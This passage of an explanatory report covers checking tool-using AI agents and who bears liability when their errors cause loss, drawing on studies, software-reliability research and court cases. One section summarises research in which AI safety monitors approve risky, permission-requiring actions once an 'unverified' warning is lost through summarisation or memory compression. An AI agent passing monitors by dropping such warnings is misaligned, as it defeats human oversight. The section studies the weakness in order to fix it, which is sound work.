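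Across the experiment, gates, which needed no model calls, made 24 rejections, 8 of which led to a different answer that passed. Judges that reviewed answers made 3 rejections, 1 of which led to a new answer that passed. Another judge reviewed plans and rejected all 5 it saw because they couldn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. As Afoud and Wu point out, the versions with gates also blocked repeated identical tool calls, and that alone might have stopped the endless loops. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot can't show whether gates catch silent errors.

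One of the runs shows what step checks can miss. The agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of Ignacio Esparza's birth continent for England. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza came from Guadalajara, Mexico, but then chose the wrong navigator, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. In the next step, it looked for who explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, although that result was a person, and it returned James Cook.

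Every result passed every gate because it had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. A rule comparing each step's output with the input the next step needs would have stopped the run, but the pilot had none. As in the M.I.T. network, the checks covered the parts but not the connections between them. The final check didn't help because the agent never produced a final answer.

Judges can still help find new gates. In one run, a judge rejected an answer that was just a literal placeholder but had passed all seven answer gates. Afoud and Wu then added a gate for that error in three lines of code. They suggest running judges during development, writing rules for the errors they repeatedly catch, and keeping judges in the finished system only for questions of meaning.

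### Verifiers that call tools

A model that checks reasoning can use tools too. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, had small models write up to 64 solutions to each mathematics problem and then score them:

score of a solution = f × r

Here f is 1 if the solution passes a check with a tool and 0 if it fails, and r is a model's rating of the reasoning. The final answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total score. For mathematics, the verifier writes a program that redoes the calculations.

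With this method, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on a standard set of competition problems, although the larger model wrote only one solution per problem. The tool check helped most with arithmetic-heavy subjects such as algebra and number theory, but it lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems. The method permanently discards any solution with f = 0, so it can't recover a correct solution that it wrongly rejects. A program that redoes a solution's own arithmetic would probably accept the 30% in the revenue example.

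When the tool is a search engine, the verifier depends on the documents the search returns. On health questions, the small model scored 31.1% without the tool check, 34.1% when the check used Wikipedia pages, and 43.0% when it used documents GPT-4o had written for the purpose. The 43.0% score partly reflects information supplied by GPT-4o. On economics questions, the model scored 44.7% with either kind of document.

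Much of a verifier's benefit can come from its training rather than its tool. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search medical texts while it judged answers to exam questions. Using a trained verifier that couldn't search to choose among a generator's answers raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. Search also added about one point with another generator. The verifier searched textbooks and abstracts of medical papers, which may lack recent findings and information on rare diseases.

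### Checks that fail together

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two sources each give a wrong price rise 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If one copies the other, both are wrong 10% of the time. In between, for two sources with the same error rate q,

P(both wrong) = q² + ρ·q(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent sources to 1 for copies. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the chance that both are wrong from 1% to 3.7%.

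Separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea with 27 programs, which students at two universities wrote from one specification without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

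Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some test cases, eight programs failed at once. The worst program failed less than 1% of the time. If all 27 had failed at that rate independently, the chance of eight failing together on even one of the million cases would have been less than 1 in 5,000.

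The programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may explain why they made mistakes in the same places. A follow-up analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that small differences in how teams work would do little to reduce shared failures. Supporters of the voting method disputed the original experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The finding has become relevant again because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

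Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models' answers to questions both got wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. The more accurate models in the study tended to have more closely correlated errors, so choosing two strong models doesn't ensure an independent check.

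In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Weak models in the vote could explain part of that gap, but 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

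Disagreement between two results is still a useful reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An agent can likewise refer a disagreement to a person.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to add a particular check depends on six quantities. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error, and L the loss if the error gets through. Let c be the cost of running the check, f the chance that it flags a correct step, and F the cost of that false alarm. The check pays if

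p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the resources used to run it plus the average loss from its false alarms.

Take d = 0.6 and f = 0.27, which are close to the rates at which Kraishan's agents questioned wrong and correct tool results. If a step is wrong 5% of the time, an error costs 100, a check costs 1 and a false alarm costs 5, then

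0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3.0

1 + 0.95 × 0.27 × 5 ≈ 2.3

The check is worth running, but only by a small margin. If fewer than about 3.8% of steps were wrong, skipping it would be better. The rule also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss. If the agent can repair only half of the errors it catches, the left side falls to 1.5 and the check is no longer worth running.

A second check of the same kind is harder to justify, because a step that has passed the first check has only a 2.8% chance of being wrong, down from 5%. Even if the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, it would save about 1.7 and use about 2.3. If it tends to miss the same errors as the first, it would save less.

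We can use the same rule to value an independent second source. If the first source is wrong 10% of the time, an independent source with the same error rate will disagree with at least 90% of its errors and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. With the same L and F, adding the second source saves at least 9 and uses c + 0.45, so it is worthwhile if c is below about 8.5. A copy of the first source never disagrees with it, so adding one catches no errors and isn't worthwhile for any c above zero.

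A gate can be worth using even if it catches few errors. If 5% of steps are wrong, a gate that costs 0.01, catches 5% of the errors in a step and never raises a false alarm saves 0.25 per use. So it makes sense to put gates at nearly every step and reserve expensive checks for steps where errors are likely or costly, such as just before a payment.

In the revenue example, a gate can confirm that the figure in the answer matches the last tool result. The price rise needs an independent lookup, and a person or an automated check must also compare the code with the question. Because the example has only two steps, the lookup can happen at any time before the manager gets the answer. If a hundred later steps depended on the price rise, the lookup should come immediately after the search.

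### Keeping the warning attached to the claim

Later steps also need to know what nobody has checked, and that information can get lost. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested eleven monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions. The 40 actions in the test would be acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. One version of the accompanying note marked the permission as unverified and attributed it to another agent, a second said only "this action is authorized", and a third marked the permission as verified. The table shows how often five of the monitors approved.

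| Monitor | No mention of permission (%) | Marked unverified (%) | Warning removed (%) | Marked verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the warning, the monitors treated a bare claim of permission almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral approved everything even with the warning.

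The warning can be lost by accident when a model summarizes or compresses a note. When Hu had models summarize such notes, 10% to 13% of the summaries stated the permission as fact. Models that compressed notes for an agent's memory did this in 36% to 90% of cases. After a note had passed through both a summarizer and a memory compressor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when they saw the original warning.

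With the warning in place, the same three monitors also refused 47% to 100% of a separate set of harmless requests, but after the summary and compression they refused none. The warning had made them more cautious in general without making them better at telling risky requests from safe ones.

Preserving the wording about verification was not enough to fix the problem. A better summarizer kept some of that wording in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the permission in the main clause and added at the end that verification was unavailable. Telling monitors to accept only verified permission removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it worse in a third, and led Llama to refuse many more legitimate requests.

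Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that the monitor would read directly, but did not build or test such a system. In Jiao and colleagues' work on repeated claims, attaching an earlier verdict to a summary prevented most of the wrong answers, which offers some support for Hu's recommendation.

In the revenue example, the runtime could store the 25% with a field marking it as not checked against a second source. It could then copy that field to the 208 million and the 4%, which both depend on the 25%, and add a warning to the final answer instead of relying on the model to mention it.

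## Who answers for an error that came through a tool

Suppose a consulting firm uses an agent to prepare reports for clients. The agent searches for the price rise without naming the year, finds a page that gives 15%, the figure for an earlier year, and reports real growth of 13% instead of 4%. A consultant signs the report. The client relies on the report to expand its business and loses money.

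An error like this raises three separate questions: which step caused the loss, who could have prevented it, and who has to pay. Here, the badly worded search caused the loss, the consultant could have prevented it by looking up the official index, and the firm may have to pay because the client hired it. Tracing the error through the log identifies only the cause.

### What each party could have done

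At least six parties had a chance to stop the wrong index. The costs in this table are rough guesses for the example.

| Party | Possible precaution | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data publisher | Print the year next to the figure | A few minutes, once | Doesn't know who relies on the page |
| Search provider | Return a date with every result | Some engineering, shared among all customers | Can't tell which year the agent needs |
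| Model provider | Train the model to name the year and notice old figures | High, but every customer benefits | Can't guarantee any single run |
| Agent developer | Add an automatic lookup in the official index | A few days' work, plus one call per run | Has to anticipate this kind of error |
| Consulting firm | Test the agent on old reports and decide which figures a person must check | Some staff time | Can't change the model or the search engine |
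| Consultant | Look up the official index | About five minutes per figure | May have hundreds of figures to check |

When an error comes through a tool, each party involved can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in a 1996 essay on computers and accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the essay's four barriers to accountability in the context of machine learning. Besides many hands, the barriers are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, that people blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

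All four apply to the consulting firm's agent. People chose to deploy it without a check on the year. Blaming the computer is still especially tempting with an agent, because the model chose the search terms and no person approved them.

### Where to put the loss

One position is that the business that deploys the agent should answer for the error. The deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it, and knows better than any supplier how much a wrong figure could cost. The client also dealt directly with the deployer, so it can claim from the deployer without learning which of six parties made the mistake. The deployer can then try to recover the money from its suppliers. The main objection is that a small firm can't inspect the model or the search engine, and its contracts may prevent it from recovering anything.

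Another position is that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider, and the aim is to minimize the combined cost of errors and precautions. This is appealing for hybrid chains because the party best placed to prevent an error depends on the error. The maker of a faulty calculator can fix it once for everybody, but only someone who knows the client's question can tell that the program answers a different one.

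Finding the cheapest avoider is harder than it sounds, though. Suppose the firm writes 1,000 reports a year, 2% of them use a wrong index, and each wrong report costs a client 5,000 on average. The consultants' lookup costs 5 per report and catches 90% of the errors. The developer's automatic lookup costs 2,000 a year and catches 80%. If the two checks miss errors independently, the yearly figures are:

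| Checks in use | Cost of checking | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Developer's lookup | 2,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Consultants' lookup | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Both | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

Using both checks gives the lowest total cost. If only one is used, the consultants' check gives a lower total than the developer's, even though it costs more to run. If the law put the whole loss on the firm, the firm would still gain by paying the developer 2,000 for the automatic lookup, since that would cut the remaining loss by 8,000. But the firm would have to know that such a check is possible and be able to tell whether the developer had built it. A court would also need estimates of all these numbers, and it would have to decide which step failed, which even experts reading the same trace often disagree about.

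The third position is to share liability along the supply chain. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the full amount from any liable party, and the parties then divide it among themselves. This addresses the problem of many hands, because no liable party can avoid paying the victim by blaming another. It also protects the victim if one company goes bankrupt. However, a rich company with a small part in the error may have to pay the share of a bankrupt one with a large part. Dividing the bill also reopens the dispute over what caused the error, but only after the victim has been paid.

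For a client who can't see the log, claiming from the deployer or any liable party is much more practical than identifying the cheapest avoider. The cheapest-avoider test is more useful afterwards, when companies with access to the records divide the loss or negotiate their next contract.

### Too little control, too much blame

All three positions assume that somebody had enough control to be answerable. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that this assumption can fail for learning machines. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, an operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, so the operator answers for the consequences when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.

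A machine that changes its own behavior upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

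The consulting firm's agent raises a similar difficulty even if the model never learns between runs, because its behavior depends on the pages a search returns that day. But a company doesn't have to predict a particular error to know that errors will happen. If 2% of reports contain a wrong index, the firm can add a check, buy insurance or stop using the agent. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

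The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require a company to compensate someone without finding that it did anything wrong. Nissenbaum's essay recommended this strict liability for some software, while keeping the duty to compensate separate from blame.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns of the reverse problem, in which a person who had little control gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization for ethnographers working in industry, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, and the technology's reputation stays intact. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to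 take over a plane that automation usually flew. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

The consultant could easily end up in the same position. If a report contains 200 figures and each takes five minutes to check, a full review takes almost 17 hours. A consultant with one hour can check 12 figures, and if those are chosen at random, they have a 6% chance of including the wrong index. The signature on the report would still cover all 200. So before blaming the reviewer, one should ask how much time the firm allowed and whether the reviewer could see the sources.

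### The airline chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided who should pay without finding out which step had failed. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

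The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the correct page, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

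Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The result would have been the same whether the error came from a language model, an outdated document or a fixed script. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and in February 2023 an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares should come to $464.23, not $474.23.

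The case is a weak precedent, though people often cite it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a private-law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. The tribunal didn't consider whether a chatbot supplier should share the loss, and didn't have to decide what would happen if the chatbot had displayed a warning that its answers might be wrong.

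### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts expect much more checking from professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT had supplied the case. The lawyers made things worse by defending the decisions after the other side and the court couldn't find them.

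In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer used several AI tools, including specialized legal research products, to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm. They used it in a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. A special master handling part of the case for the court ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Using tools built for legal research didn't excuse the lawyers from checking the results.

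In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London said that lawyers have a duty to check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research. In one of the two cases before the court, a solicitor had relied on citations researched by the client.

A customer can therefore act reasonably without following a link, while a lawyer who doesn't look up a case can face sanctions. This fits the cheapest-avoider test, because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, has the training to read it, and owes the court a personal duty to get it right. These lawyers weren't moral crumple zones, since they controlled what they filed. But the judges ruled on duties to the court, not on whether the company that sold the tool should compensate the lawyer or the client.

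### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, expressly including software, without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* set that start date by changing "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026". No court has yet applied the new rules to a product they cover.

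The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) wouldn't help the consulting firm's client. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Its preamble states that purely economic losses don't trigger liability. Money lost on a bad investment because of a wrong growth rate is a purely economic loss, so the client would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

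Liability would be different if someone were injured. Suppose a consumer health app uses a model and a separate calculator to work out a dose. The calculator confuses milligrams with micrograms, and a user becomes seriously ill. The app's manufacturer is liable for integrating a defective component, and the calculator's manufacturer is liable too. The user can claim the full amount from either. If the calculator was free software that its author supplied outside any business, the author isn't liable, but the app's manufacturer can be.

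The table applies the directive's text to the types of error that hybrid chains produce. These are likely readings, not settled law.

| What went wrong in the health app | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| The app sent the calculator the wrong formula | The app's manufacturer |
| The calculator computed the right formula wrongly | The manufacturers of the app and the calculator |
| A data feed built into the app was wrong | The app's manufacturer and the feed's provider |
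| The app relied on a false web page from an open search | The app's manufacturer, if people could expect it to be safer than that |
| The model misreported a correct result | The app's manufacturer, and perhaps the model's |

The false web page is the hardest case. The preamble treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but it excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. It also counts a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component. A licensed feed of drug data looks like the traffic data, while a blog post that the agent found looks more like an e-book. The app's own answer raises a similar doubt, because a court would have to decide whether a wrong sentence about a dose shows a defect in the software or is merely false information.

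The app's manufacturer wouldn't owe the victim less because a third party planted the false page, but it could owe less if the victim was careless. A component manufacturer has a defense if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer. That would protect a calculator company whose tool correctly computed the wrong formula.

### Getting the evidence

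The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the relevant records are usually on the company's computers. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is proportionate and trade secrets are protected. The court can require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand, and according to the preamble, it can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. A company might therefore have to explain a trace instead of handing over millions of lines of it.

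The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose what it should. It makes the same presumption if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the preamble includes products without legally required logging. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and a complete log or a receipt signed by the tool's provider could help.

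### Logging and supervision under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people can repay a loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes loan assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents, probably including the consulting firm's, don't count as high-risk.

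*Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The log must help identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. Except for some biometric systems, the article doesn't list what each record must contain, and it doesn't mention tool results or signatures. A company could therefore argue that recording the time of a search is enough, even though an auditor would also need the page the search returned.

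*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper presented at ICML, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12's requirements when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check something, which such logs don't record. In the consulting example, the log might show that the consultant approved the report but not whether anyone had asked the consultant to check the price index.

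Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, under the articles reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. That can be too short for a lawsuit. Under the product liability rules, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and in most cases the right to compensation expires only after ten years. If a company lawfully deletes a medical device's log after seven months, it may have nothing left to disclose when a patient sues in the second year. The presumption for withholding evidence might not help the patient, since it covers only evidence that the company still has.

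Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, which helps prevent moral crumple zones. A bank that gave a reviewer one minute per loan decision would struggle to show that the reviewer had the necessary support. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative.

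The tool's supplier also has duties. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. The 2026 amendments added breaches of this duty to the offenses that can lead to fines. Suppliers of public open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

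So a bank that builds its own credit agent would need such an agreement with its commercial search provider. The act doesn't require the agreement to specify who pays if the search returns a false page.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has removed one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, but it hasn't decided who should pay. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The state adopted the rule as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

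The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants may also present evidence that others were at fault. The maker of Matthias's elevator could no longer say that the elevator acted on its own, but it could still say that the half-hour wait was unforeseeable. The agent developer in the consulting example couldn't blame the agent for choosing the wrong page, but it could argue that the consultant should have checked the figure.

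Courts will find it hard to decide how precisely a company must foresee an error. Anyone who had read about search agents could have predicted that the agent would sometimes use an outdated figure, though nobody could have predicted that it would find this page on this day. If foreseeing the general risk is enough, the foreseeability defense will rarely help companies that deploy such agents. If the claimant must show that the particular error was foreseeable, something close to Matthias's gap could remain.

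### Where contracts move the loss

Between businesses, the contract may matter more than any of these theories. Software suppliers commonly exclude any promise that the results are accurate and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid over some period. Suppose the consulting firm pays its client 500,000 for a loss caused entirely by a fault in the search tool. If the firm paid the search provider 6,000 that year and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the firm recovers at most 6,000 and bears the rest.

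An indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's losses from certain claims. The firm has to check which claims the indemnity covers, since a promise to cover copyright claims wouldn't help with a wrong price index. It also has to check whether the supplier could afford to pay.

Under the European directive, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But a manufacturer can agree not to recover money from the supplier of a software component in its product if that supplier was a micro or small company when it put the component on the market. This protects small toolmakers from ruinous claims, but it leaves the manufacturer to pay for errors it may not have been able to detect.

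A company that wants to rely on its terms also has to produce them. Air Canada claimed that its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, protected it from Moffatt's claim, but it didn't give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal therefore rejected the defense without deciding whether such a term would have protected the airline.

The most useful contract terms for the consulting firm may be about records. Without the search provider's copy of the result, the firm may be unable to prove that the tool caused the error rather than its own agent's query, and then even a generous liability clause would help little. The contract can require the provider to keep raw results for as long as a client could sue, and to hand them over when a dispute starts.
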